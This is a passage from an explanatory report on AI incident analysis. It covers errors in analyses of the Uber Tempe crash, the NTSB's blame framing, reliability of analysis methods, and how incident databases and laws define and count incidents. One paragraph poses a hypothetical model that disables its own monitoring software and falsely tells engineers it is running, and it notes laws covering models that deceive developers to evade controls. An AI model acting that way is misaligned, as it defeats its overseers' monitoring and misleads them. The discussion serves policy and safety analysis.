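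The street lighting affects how much blame the operator deserves, because the conclusion that an attentive operator could have reacted in time depends on it. If the road was too dark for anyone to see Herzberg, it made little difference where the operator was looking. The NTSB's investigators visited the site at the same time of night and found it considerably brighter than in the video from the car's front camera, where Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. In a police test four days after the crash, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 miles an hour and knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver might have noticed Herzberg later.

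Stanton and colleagues make a smaller error in saying that the operator last looked up about half a second before the impact. The NTSB puts it at about one second. Either would have been too late, because the car needed 2.1 seconds of maximum braking to stop.

The most consequential error is about what the software detected. In their AcciMap analysis, Stanton and colleagues write that the car's automation "had identified the pedestrian" on its third attempt and activated the emergency braking, which didn't respond because Uber's engineers had disabled it. In their EAST and STEP analyses, they write that the software finally classified Herzberg as a bicycle, which agrees with the *Preliminary Report*. Fortune (2018), citing the preliminary findings, also reported that the car detected her while its automatic braking system was disabled.

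This version confuses two braking systems. Volvo's was off. Uber's could brake, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second and then brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. The confusion is understandable, because the *Preliminary Report* stated that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, and the NTSB gave the fuller explanation only in 2019.

The AcciMap may have missed one of the most effective remedies partly because of one factual error. If the software had recognised a pedestrian and only the braking had been at fault, the obvious remedy would be to keep automatic braking switched on, which is on the AcciMap list. None of the list's 21 recommendations is to change how Uber's software classified or tracked people. Uber did this after the crash, and the new software allows for people crossing away from crosswalks and keeps an object's earlier positions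 when its classification changes. When Uber simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of the software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

Several of the analyses also treat Herzberg as having ignored a sign telling her to use the crosswalk, and the FRAM diagram shows reading the sign as one of the functions that failed. But the signs on the side of the median where she stepped into the road faced the traffic, so she would have been behind them. She may have passed signs on the other side if she crossed the southbound lanes first, but the NTSB couldn't determine how she got to the median. After the crash, the city added signs that people on the median can read.

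None of the eight methods has a step that would have caught these mistakes. STEP comes closest, because its analysts should record a source for every event on the timeline, which makes checking easier. Comparing the results of several methods can also help. Anyone who had compared the AcciMap and STEP analyses would have noticed that the software's final classification couldn't have been both a pedestrian and a bicycle.

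Stanton thought new details about the Tempe crash were unlikely to change the comparison of methods. That is reasonable for a question such as whether HFACS has a level for government, because the answer doesn't depend on the crash, but it is much less reasonable for the recommendations.

### The NTSB's probable cause

The NTSB had better facts, but its reports follow a set format, stating a probable cause and then listing contributing factors. For Tempe, the probable cause was that the vehicle operator, distracted by her phone, failed "to monitor the driving environment" and the driving system. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three to Uber's "inadequate safety culture".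 It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The probable cause is a poor guide to the rest of the report. The abstract says the investigation focused on Uber's safety culture and on the need for rules about testing. Of the report's 19 findings, two are mainly about the operator's conduct and 11 are about Uber's system or how Uber managed it. All six recommendations go to organisations: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle officials and one to Uber.

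The format required the Board to put something first, but the Board chose what. The case for naming the operator is that she broke a rule she knew about, right before the crash, and that the crash probably wouldn't have happened if she had been watching. But Volvo's braking would probably have prevented it too, going by the simulations, and so would Uber's later software, so asking what would have prevented the crash doesn't single out the operator. The NTSB also describes her distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency" and concludes from the research that people are very poor at watching automated systems for failures. The probable cause is therefore something the NTSB would expect of many people in that seat.

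The NTSB had done something similar in two earlier crashes involving less advanced automation, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Culver City, California, in 2018. In both, the probable cause included the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation. The three cases might suggest a bias towards naming the driver as a cause, or they might equally reflect three inattentive drivers. Telling these apart would take evidence that the companies' decisions mattered more than the NTSB's wording implies. For Tempe, most of that evidence is in the NTSB's own findings, because the investigators identified the organisational factors but, given the format, ranked them second.

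Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, agreed with the report but added his own statement. He wrote that the crash was no accident because it was "predictable and avoidable", and he criticised nearly everyone involved. The operator had looked at her phone 23 times in the last three minutes. Herzberg had chosen to cross in the dark, well away from a crosswalk, and Landsberg argued that mentioning this was not victim-blaming. Uber had installed cameras to monitor its operators, but nobody was reviewing the footage.

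Landsberg writes "Automation complacency!" twice, first about the operator, who had completed the same route 73 times, and then about Uber, which removed the second person from the car because everything was going so well. On this view, the operator and her employer made much the same mistake, so ranking one as the cause and the other as a contributor looks rather arbitrary.

He criticises the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, at greater length than any other public body. It had issued only voluntary guidance on automated vehicles. The statement of probable cause and contributing factors does not mention NHTSA, even though two of the six recommendations are addressed to it.

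The difference between the NTSB's six recommendations and the AcciMap's 21 is weak evidence that AcciMap is more thorough, because the NTSB had fewer changes left to recommend. By the time it reported, 20 months after the crash, Uber had put a second operator back in each car and kept Volvo's braking on, and the city had replaced the brick paving with rocks. Stanton and colleagues recommended versions of all three changes.

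### Who took the blame

Criminal law imposes another format, because a prosecutor has to charge a particular person or company with a particular offence. In a March 2019 letter, Sheila Polk, the county attorney of Yavapai County, Arizona, wrote that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Polk was handling the case because the prosecutors in Tempe's own county had a conflict of interest. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family but never faced a criminal charge.

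The wording of the NTSB's final report can't explain Polk's decision about Uber, which came eight months earlier. The NTSB stresses that it doesn't assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. But a newspaper reader who saw the probable cause in 2019 and the indictment in 2020 could easily have thought that one confirmed the other.

The human operator in this crash may have been what Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. An operator can protect a technology, and the company behind it, by taking the blame for a failure they had only limited control over. Elish developed the idea from older disasters, including the nuclear accident at Three Mile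 Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

The Tempe crash fits Elish's description in some ways. The operator is the only party who was convicted. She was doing a job that people do badly, alone, in a car that gave her no useful warning. But she had more control than Elish's idea suggests, at least in the last few seconds. Her steering wheel and brake pedal worked, and the NTSB found that she would probably have had time to use them. She was also breaking a rule meant to prevent this kind of crash.

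The moral crumple zone is also a framework, and an analyst who expects to find a scapegoat may give too little weight to the operator's phone use. It would be fairer to divide responsibility by what each party could have changed. The operator could have put her phone away, but she could not bring back the second operator or turn on Volvo's automatic braking. Uber did both before it resumed testing in December 2018.

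## Whether analysts using the same framework agree

Nobody knows how different the eight Tempe analyses would have been if a second team had done them. If two teams using AcciMap disagree with each other as much as they disagree with a team using STAMP-CAST, the lessons depend mostly on who does the analysis and little on the method.

Researchers who test whether analysts agree measure two kinds of reliability. Inter-rater reliability is how closely different analysts' results agree, and intra-rater reliability is how closely one analyst's results agree on two occasions. Validity is a separate measure of how well a method finds the factors that actually contributed to the incident. Suppose two engineers at the online shop both blame the language model for the refund promise, and both blame it again when they reread the transcript a month later. Their analysis is reliable in both senses, but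 it isn't valid if the main problem was that nobody tested the chatbot.

### Correcting for lucky agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases that two people label the same way. But people who label at random will sometimes agree by luck, and they will do so more often if they both use one label much more than the other. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

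kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than luck would produce.

Suppose two annotators label 100 AI incidents as either "technical fault" or "misuse". They agree that 70 are faults and 10 are misuse. They disagree about the other 20, of which each annotator labels 10 as faults and 10 as misuse. Their observed agreement is 80%.

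Each annotator used "technical fault" 80 times and "misuse" 20 times. If they had assigned the labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "technical fault" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "misuse" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

The low score reflects a real problem with "misuse". Each annotator lists 20 misuse incidents, half of which the other annotator rejects. Conclusions about misuse drawn from only one list would be unreliable, despite the 80% agreement.

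Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If the annotators had agreed on 40 faults and 40 cases of misuse and split the other 20 as before, they would still have agreed 80% of the time, but chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.6. Comparing kappas from collections of incidents with very different mixes of labels is therefore risky. Many researchers follow a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch in calling a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but these cut-offs are only conventions.

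### Thirty analysts and the Tempe crash

In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2023) had 30 people analyse the Tempe crash twice, four weeks apart. Each person used AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and a newer method, AcciNet (Accident Network), in which analysts connect contributing factors to a map of the tasks that people and machines carry out.

The participants worked in safety or related jobs, and 24 of them had a master's degree or a doctorate. But only eight rated their own expertise in AcciMap as medium or high, and only two did so for STAMP-CAST. At a one-day workshop, the researchers taught them each method and had them practise on the capsizing of a ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. The participants then had an hour per method to analyse the Tempe crash under exam conditions. They repeated all of this at a second workshop.

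The researchers gave the analysts lists of factors that had contributed to the crash, so the analysts didn't have to identify them. With AcciMap, they placed 37 factors on a chart with eight levels and drew arrows to show which factors had influenced which. With STAMP-CAST, they matched 17 factors to 14 controls and feedback channels in a ready-made diagram, then classified each failure. With AcciNet, they matched 35 factors to 19 tasks and classified those too.

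Hulme and colleagues scored agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes account of the options that two analyses both chose and those both left out. A score of 1 means the analyses are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and 0.8 counts as strong agreement. The scores comparing one analyst's work over time are averages, and those comparing different analysts are medians.

| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart | Different analysts |
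|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

None of the methods came close to 0.8. AcciMap users were fairly consistent about which level a factor belonged to, but not about the arrows, which represent causal claims, such as that Arizona's light rules contributed to Uber's poor oversight. On average, only 36% of the arrows a person drew at the second workshop matched arrows from the first. Between two different people, the typical match was 27%. A reader of a single AcciMap has more reason to be cautious about the arrows than about the levels.

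Hulme and colleagues suggest that practitioners consider STAMP-CAST because different analysts agreed more when using it. They think the ready-made diagram and simple categories may have helped. The shorter list of factors may also have helped. The comparison between analysts used only ten of the 30 participants. Its 90 comparisons per method were 45 pairs of people counted in both directions, so the evidence for STAMP-CAST's advantage is weaker than the number 90 suggests.

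STAMP-CAST users agreed with each other about as much as they agreed with their own earlier analyses, possibly because the two comparisons drew on different data. The comparison between analysts used only the second workshop, by which time everyone had been through the training twice, and only people with at least five years' experience. The comparison over time included everyone's first attempts, so some of the apparent inconsistency between earlier and later analyses may be due to learning.

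In a real investigation, agreement would probably be lower, because investigators have to find the factors themselves and STAMP-CAST users also have to draw the diagram. Hulme and colleagues describe a healthcare study by Igene, Johnson and Long in which three teams made their own AcciMaps, with 15, 21 and 31 causal links. The teams agreed more about factors close to the event than about factors higher in the organisation.

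*Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021), an earlier test of the same three methods, compared participants' analyses with those of experts and again found only weak to moderate agreement. The paper calls this a test of validity, but it is one only in a limited sense, since the experts could be wrong too.

### Do people agree about HFACS?

HFACS, the aviation method with four levels of failure, requires less judgement about how factors connect, because analysts mainly choose a category for each factor. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) had 125 safety professionals classify 95 causal factors from real accidents right after a two-day training workshop, and again two weeks later. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa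 but works for any number of people. They judged HFACS reliable, and found that participants agreed slightly more with their own earlier choices than with one another's.

This test was large but rather easy. The researchers had picked five factors to fit each of the 19 HFACS categories, whereas real accidents also produce factors that fit two categories or none. The participants had just finished their training, and two of the researchers, Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, had developed HFACS.

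Tests closer to everyday work have had mixed results. *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents* covers 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force between 1978 and 2002. Kappas for the 18 HFACS categories ranged from 0.44 to 0.83, so coders agreed much more on some categories than on others. The researchers also found differences between Taiwan and the United States in failures of supervision and organisation. If separate teams coded the two countries' accidents, part of that difference could be due to differences in how the teams coded.

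*Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, a study in military air traffic control, found low agreement about categories among both controllers and human factors specialists, so the specialists' training apparently wasn't enough to make them agree.

People also disagree about how to sum up the evidence. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell's *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable reliability. Bruce Burnham, of the US Air Force Safety Center, replied that only three studies had specifically tested whether different people agreed, and that two of those had found HFACS unreliable. He added that in October 2015 the US Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents because the military version of HFACS was unreliable. Burnham's objection is serious, because a study designed to test agreement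 deserves more weight than a score reported in passing, but three studies are too few to settle the matter.

### Several methods, one accident

Researchers often compare methods by applying several to one accident, but if a different analyst uses each method, either the method or the analyst could explain differences in the results. *Systems-based accident analysis methods* (Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter, 2012) compared AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP on the Mangatepopo gorge accident in New Zealand, in which six students and their teacher drowned. A different analyst applied each method independently, and the results differed significantly. The methods may have caused the differences, but three analysts using the same method might have differed too.

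Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, divided the work differently. They studied a 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg, in north-west England, which killed one passenger. The train derailed at a set of points whose parts had come loose and broken, five days after a track manager forgot to inspect them. Underwood analysed the derailment with STAMP and with an Australian method based on the Swiss cheese model, and Waterson analysed it with AcciMap. They then swapped results and discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus.

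Discussion between analysts can correct mistakes, but it also removes the differences that a reliability test measures. Underwood and Waterson rated AcciMap's reliability as low and that of the other two methods as moderate, based mainly on how much guidance each gives its users. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective without a formal test. They also say that, with more resources, each of them would ideally have analysed the derailment with every method.

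*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) comes closer to separating the two effects. It compares four analyses of the *Sewol* ferry disaster in South Korea, two using AcciMap and two using STAMP, by counting the causal factors they shared. The two AcciMap analyses overlapped by 38% and the two STAMP analyses by 65%. The overlap between analyses that used different methods was as low as 8%.

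Analyses using different methods overlapped much less than analyses using the same method, which suggests that the method matters and that differences between analysts are not the whole explanation. But there were only two analyses per method, so the two STAMP teams may have happened to think alike. Some of the gap may also come from wording, because a STAMP analyst might write "inadequate feedback to the regulator" where an AcciMap analyst writes "regulator did not act".

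The counting also involves judgement. In an earlier conference version, *Four studies, two methods and one accident* (2017), the same researchers reported overlaps of 31% for AcciMap and 61% for STAMP. They concluded then that each study's recommendations reflected "the focus and knowledge of the analyst", but in 2018 they emphasised the methods, saying that STAMP analyses led to recommendations across more levels of the system. Both explanations fit, because the studies differed in their analysts as well as their methods.

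### Agreement about AI incidents

People who label AI incidents face the same problem. Annotators for the AI Incident Database kept refining the harm taxonomy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, but never eliminated the differences between them. Paeth and colleagues attribute the remaining differences partly to the annotators' cultural and personal experiences, but don't give an agreement score, so it is hard to say how large the differences are.

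Some of those differences may be impossible to remove. The CSET taxonomy distinguishes tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, which people usually can't observe directly. One entry in the database concerns YouTube's recommendation system, which reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. Paeth and colleagues say it is unclear whether those viewers were directly harmed. Two careful annotators could read the same reports and disagree about whether harm occurred, and a longer definition of harm might not help them agree.

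*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement scores for a taxonomy of AI security incidents. Three of the researchers tagged five incidents and compared their tags using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags two people share by the number that either of them used. If one person tags an incident "chatbot, data leak, finance" and another tags it "chatbot, data leak, health", they share two tags out of four and score 0.5. The scores for the five incidents ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 and averaged 0.71.

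Bieringer and colleagues call this good agreement, but five incidents is a very small sample, and the Jaccard index doesn't correct for chance agreement, as kappa does. The coders also helped write the taxonomy, so outsiders would probably agree less with each other.

The coders disagreed most about harm, a subject two of them knew much less about than the third. They also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other AI systems. This second disagreement is worrying for anyone who wants to learn from incidents, because a company reading about the failure of someone else's chatbot mainly wants to know whether its own could fail the same way.

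Bieringer and colleagues also tried ChatGPT as a coder on cases from the AI Incident Database. Its agreement with the human coders was about 0.55. The fair comparison is the humans' agreement with each other, which was 0.71, since a model can't be expected to agree with people much more than they agree among themselves. Bieringer and colleagues recommend using language models only to support human annotators. Language models have improved quickly, so a current one might do better.

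A language model, like those behind the MIT AI Incident Tracker, may also be more consistent than a team of people, who can lose focus after hundreds of incidents or leave for other jobs. But if the model misapplies a category, it may do so in the same way every time, and running it again would then only repeat the mistake.

### Agreement on an incomplete answer

Analysts who agree can still all make the same mistake. HFACS has no level for government, so analysts using it could agree perfectly about the Tempe crash, with a kappa of 1, without any of them recording that Arizona allowed the testing with so few conditions.

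Shared sources can have the same effect. Underwood and Waterson both worked from the official report on Grayrigg, which had no information about the role of national government, so the top level of Waterson's AcciMap stayed empty. A second analyst using the same report would presumably have left it empty too.

Trying to improve reliability can make a framework less complete. Suppose annotators keep disagreeing about a taxonomy's "inadequate launch approval" category because news stories rarely explain how a company approved a product. Deleting the category will probably raise the taxonomy's kappa, but its charts will no longer show rushed launches. The three healthcare teams agreed least about the organisation, which suggests that this danger is realistic. Choosing frameworks by reliability alone would tend to favour those that focus on the immediate event.

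Disagreement between analysts is still not a good sign. Hulme and colleagues argue that a method has to be reliable before it can be valid, and that combining several unreliable analyses adds false factors as well as true ones. They are right that a company shouldn't base an expensive change on one analysis that a second analyst would contradict. But reliability is only a minimum requirement, and a high reliability score doesn't show which factors a framework leaves out.

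### How to separate the method from the analyst

Hulme and colleagues had each participant use every method, which is a good way to keep differences between people from looking like differences between methods. But because the researchers gave participants the factors, they couldn't test whether the methods lead people to find different ones.

A better experiment could use 24 analysts, three methods and three incidents. Each analyst would use each method once, on a different incident, so that what they learned about an incident using one method couldn't influence their analysis using another. Every combination of method and incident would then have eight analyses. The researchers would vary the order of the methods and give everyone the same raw evidence, such as logs, interviews and company emails, instead of a list of factors. Other people, who didn't know which method each analyst had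 used, would put the findings into common wording and then compare them.

If the eight AcciMap analyses of an incident resembled one another much more than they resembled the STAMP analyses, the choice of method would be affecting the analyses. If they differed from one another as much as they differed from the STAMP analyses, the choice of analyst would matter more. Collecting the analysts' recommendations as well would show whether any effect of the method extended to the lessons they drew.

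To detect bias, the researchers would also need to know what contributed to each incident. They could choose incidents where later evidence settled some of the facts, or stage incidents with several planted problems, such as a model fault and a skipped launch test. They could then record which problems each method's users missed.

Such an experiment would take a lot of time. Participants in Hulme and colleagues' study spent 180 hours on their analyses, and they worked from ready-made lists. The 24 analysts would have to produce 72 analyses from raw evidence. At two working days per analysis, that would take 144 working days, not counting the time needed to compare the results.

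## What counts as an incident and how incidents are counted

Everyone in those reliability tests analysed an incident that a researcher had already chosen. Outside experiments, people choose incidents by applying a definition, and an event that doesn't meet it is never labelled or used to make recommendations.

### What the definitions require

The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Paeth and colleagues explain that near harm means the system would have caused harm if something in its surroundings hadn't prevented it. The AIAAIC Repository also accepts potential harm, but only from an event that "becomes public".

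The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it leads to actual harm; otherwise, the event can only be a hazard. The OECD's definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues compare with the others, covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human, labour or intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

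The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" with a similar list, but most of its thresholds are higher. For example, harm to a person's health must be serious, and a disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most heavily trained AI models. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), there are four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require harm. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and a developer's loss of control of a model, if either results in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single event. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its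 developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four.

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report an incident. New York's allows 72 hours but takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

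The EU's reporting rules are less clear. The duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems began to apply on 2 August 2026. But a law passed that summer postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* nevertheless lists the reporting duty as in force for AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office, which gained the power to enforce it in August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Even so, Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that the Act covered a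 recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face but may not cover future ones.

### Three test cases

Three events show how much these definitions differ: a self-driving car runs a red light and hits nobody, a model deceives its developer without causing damage, and a data centre's gas turbines pollute the air. The AI Incident Database has recorded the first kind of event and AIAAIC the third. The other verdicts in the table are based on the wording of each definition, and a regulator or editor might disagree with some of them.

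| Definition | Is harm necessary? | Red light, nobody hit | Deception, no damage | Turbine pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | No, near harm is enough | Incident | Probably an "issue" | Doubtful |
| AIAAIC | No, but the event must become public | Incident, if public | Incident, if public | Incident |
| OECD | Yes | Hazard | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Arguably an incident |
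| EU AI Act | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Yes, except for deception | No | Yes, under certain conditions | No |

The red-light case, Incident 8 in the AI Incident Database, involved Uber's cars. Someone who studied only cases of actual harm would not learn that a company's cars had trouble with red lights until one of them had hit somebody.

For the second case, suppose a model working inside an AI company switches off part of the software that monitors it and tells the engineers that it is all still running. An engineer notices an hour later, before any harm has occurred. The AI Incident Database would probably file this as an "issue", its term for an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. In California, the company would have to report it only if the model's behaviour showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the company itself would make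 that judgment first. It wouldn't have to report the same behaviour if it occurred in an evaluation designed to provoke it. That exception is sensible, since companies might otherwise avoid running such tests, but it keeps some of the clearest evidence of deception out of the state's records.

Other companies may not learn much even from the cases that developers report. California and New York both exempt the reports from public records laws. Each state will publish anonymised summaries every year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

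The third case is an AIAAIC entry about smog from gas turbines at a data centre belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, argue that this isn't an AI incident because no AI application caused it. They are probably right under the EU's wording, which requires an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system". But the OECD includes indirect harm from developing an AI system, and burning gas to train a model could well qualify. A researcher who leaves the entry out has one less reason to recommend anything about how data centres get their power.

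Definitions built around events are also hard to apply to systems that do harm while working as intended. By 2022 the AI Incident Database had received at least nine reports about face recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that the editors were waiting for a known case in which the system had misidentified somebody. The editors could instead have treated the system's existence as a violation of Palestinians' privacy, and so as an incident from the day it was switched on. The paper proposed the "issue" category partly to keep such reports. But anyone who counts only incidents will still miss them, and will see face recognition mainly as a problem of accuracy. The obvious remedy is then a more accurate system, which wouldn't help people who object to having their faces scanned at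 all.

A narrow definition can still be right for a law, because companies need to know what they must report, and an authority that received a report of every near miss might not have time to read them all. But it is a mistake to treat records that a regulator collected for one purpose as a complete account of what goes wrong with AI.

### One fault, thousands of victims

People who agree on a definition can still count incidents differently. Suppose the shop's chatbot makes its false refund promise to 4,000 customers. One person might count one incident because there is one fault to fix, while another might count 4,000 because 4,000 people lost money.

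Whether a database counts faults or victims can reverse a comparison. Suppose that in the same year, three companies' driverless cars each hit one pedestrian and one chatbot fault costs 4,000 people the price of some headphones. A database that counts faults will show three car incidents and one chatbot incident, while a database that counts victims will show three and 4,000. An engineer deciding how many things to fix would want the first count, and a consumer agency working out compensation would want the second. Neither count measures how bad the harm was, and being hit by a car is usually worse than losing the price of some headphones.

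McGregor and colleagues proposed "variants" to handle repeated, similar incidents. A variant has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as an incident already in the database. Editors file it under the original incident's number with a suffix, so AIID:2000.17 would be the seventeenth variant of Incident 2000. This saves a great deal of work, because an editor must process each new incident and someone else must then classify it. It also keeps incidents involving a single popular chatbot from dominating the database.

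But editors have to know what caused two events before they can say that the causes were the same, and reports of car crashes often don't include the technical details. The database has one incident for a pile-up in a tunnel after a Tesla braked suddenly. It also has just one incident for a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

Journalists also influence what counts as one incident. A faked video of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, has its own incident number because there was enough reporting on that one video. A whole Russian disinformation campaign in Latin America also has only one number, because reporters covered it as a campaign.

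The Dutch childcare benefits scandal doesn't fit any of these units well. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Some families faced severe debts, many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. The AI Incident Database records all of this as a single entry, Incident 101.

Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly when the faulty algorithm became part of the decisions, so the incident has no clear start. Its end is also unclear. The European Commission's draft form for serious incidents has a field for the end date but doesn't define it, and Sidhu and colleagues note that it could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. For a child in foster care, those days could be years apart. It is also unclear whether to count the scandal as one incident or as one for each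 family.

These choices affect what people learn from the case. A chart of incidents per year counts the scandal as one incident, the same as a chatbot's rude reply. An analyst who studied one family's case might conclude that an official should have checked the algorithm's accusation, while one who looked at all the families together would be more likely to ask why the accusations went on for so long.

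### How events reach the databases

Editors can apply a definition only to events they hear about, usually from journalists. McGregor and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that most of their reports came from the popular press, and the OECD's monitor relies on news articles. AIAAIC requires an event to become public, so a harm that nobody hears about isn't an incident under its definition.

Journalists look for stories that are new, dramatic or about well-known companies. A chatbot inventing a refund policy is a good story the first time but not after hundreds of cases, so press coverage of a failure may shrink as the failure becomes common. Some harms are also hard to notice. A job applicant unfairly rejected by an algorithm may never find out that an algorithm was involved. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among the key limitations of research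 on public incidents.

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harmful incidents per use × share of harmful incidents recorded

The databases supply only the number of incidents, not the amount of use needed to calculate a rate. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with shopping chatbots in one year, and databases record 50 incidents. The next year people have 400 million conversations, and the databases record 100 incidents. Recorded incidents have doubled, but the rate has halved, from one in 2 million conversations to one in 4 million.

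That calculation assumes the databases recorded the same share of incidents in both years, but the same two counts could also result from a change in that share. If the databases recorded 10% of incidents in the first year and 20% in the second, because more reporters were covering AI, there were 500 incidents each year and the rate fell by three-quarters. If the share instead dropped from 10% to 2.5%, because editors had lost interest in chatbot stories, there were 500 incidents and then 4,000, and the rate doubled.

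The rate of harm can fall even as more people are harmed. In the first version, the number of people harmed doubled in the second year. The rate is what matters to a customer deciding whether to trust a chatbot, but a regulator deciding how many investigators to hire should look at the total.

### Do databases need to measure rates?

A database editor could reply that none of this matters much, because incident databases exist to show what can go wrong, not how often it does. McGregor and colleagues modelled their "issues" on a public list of software vulnerabilities, which companies can use to fix flaws before an attack happens. One well-documented case of a chatbot inventing a refund policy is enough reason for a shop to test its own chatbot on refunds.

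That is a good defence of the databases, but it applies only to people who use them that way, and not all recent work does. *RiskNet* (2026) reports that, in its large collection of incidents from the news, 19.78% involved an AI system's lack of capability or robustness and 5.92% a compromise of privacy. It fairly presents these figures as a description of its own dataset. They don't show that unreliable AI is three times as common a problem as lost privacy, because people may be much less likely to discover a privacy leak than a crash.

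*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matches 1,901 incidents with companies' risk disclosures, using the filing in force at the time of each incident and a later one. Checking whether a company had mentioned the kind of risk involved in a single incident doesn't require a rate. But any overall percentage of incidents that companies had warned about would depend on which incidents had come to light.

An insurance paper, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), needs something like an incident rate, and tries to get one by comparing an index of incidents with an index of AI use. It finds that use is growing substantially faster than incidents. It calls the incident index "very noisy" because the index combines actual harms from the AI Incident Database, misuse that companies blocked, and lawsuits. The usage index combines user numbers, spending, and counts of tokens (the small pieces of text that models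 process). Token counts can rise sharply when AI agents take on longer tasks, even if no more people are exposed to harm.

The paper reports that its finding held up under extensive sensitivity testing, and calls its conclusion directional rather than definitive. That seems about right for the direction of *recorded* incidents. But reweighting the same sources can't show whether they are recording a smaller share of the incidents that occur. An insurer who took the finding as proof that AI was getting safer per use could therefore set premiums too low.

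Sidhu and colleagues would like researchers to forecast how often AI incidents will happen, as they already do in aviation and epidemiology. Aviation forecasters can find out how many flights there were, but AI companies don't publish comparable figures on use. Until they do, and someone estimates how many incidents go unrecorded, forecasts based on public AI records will partly predict how much news coverage incidents get.

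Selection can also matter to researchers who aren't estimating rates. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* describes a taxonomy of privacy risks that Lee and colleagues developed from 321 reported incidents, and one of AI failures that Raji and colleagues developed from 283. Researchers may need only one report to identify a new category, but they couldn't have identified one from a kind of failure that never reached the press.

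## Sorting incidents into fixed categories

After an AI incident enters a database, someone usually labels it, and most people who study incidents in bulk work from these labels. In 2024, Agarwal and Nene compared the basic records of the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC and found that neither had a field for an incident's cause. Anyone studying causes therefore has little choice but to use labels from separate taxonomies, which several groups designed for different purposes.

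### What each taxonomy records

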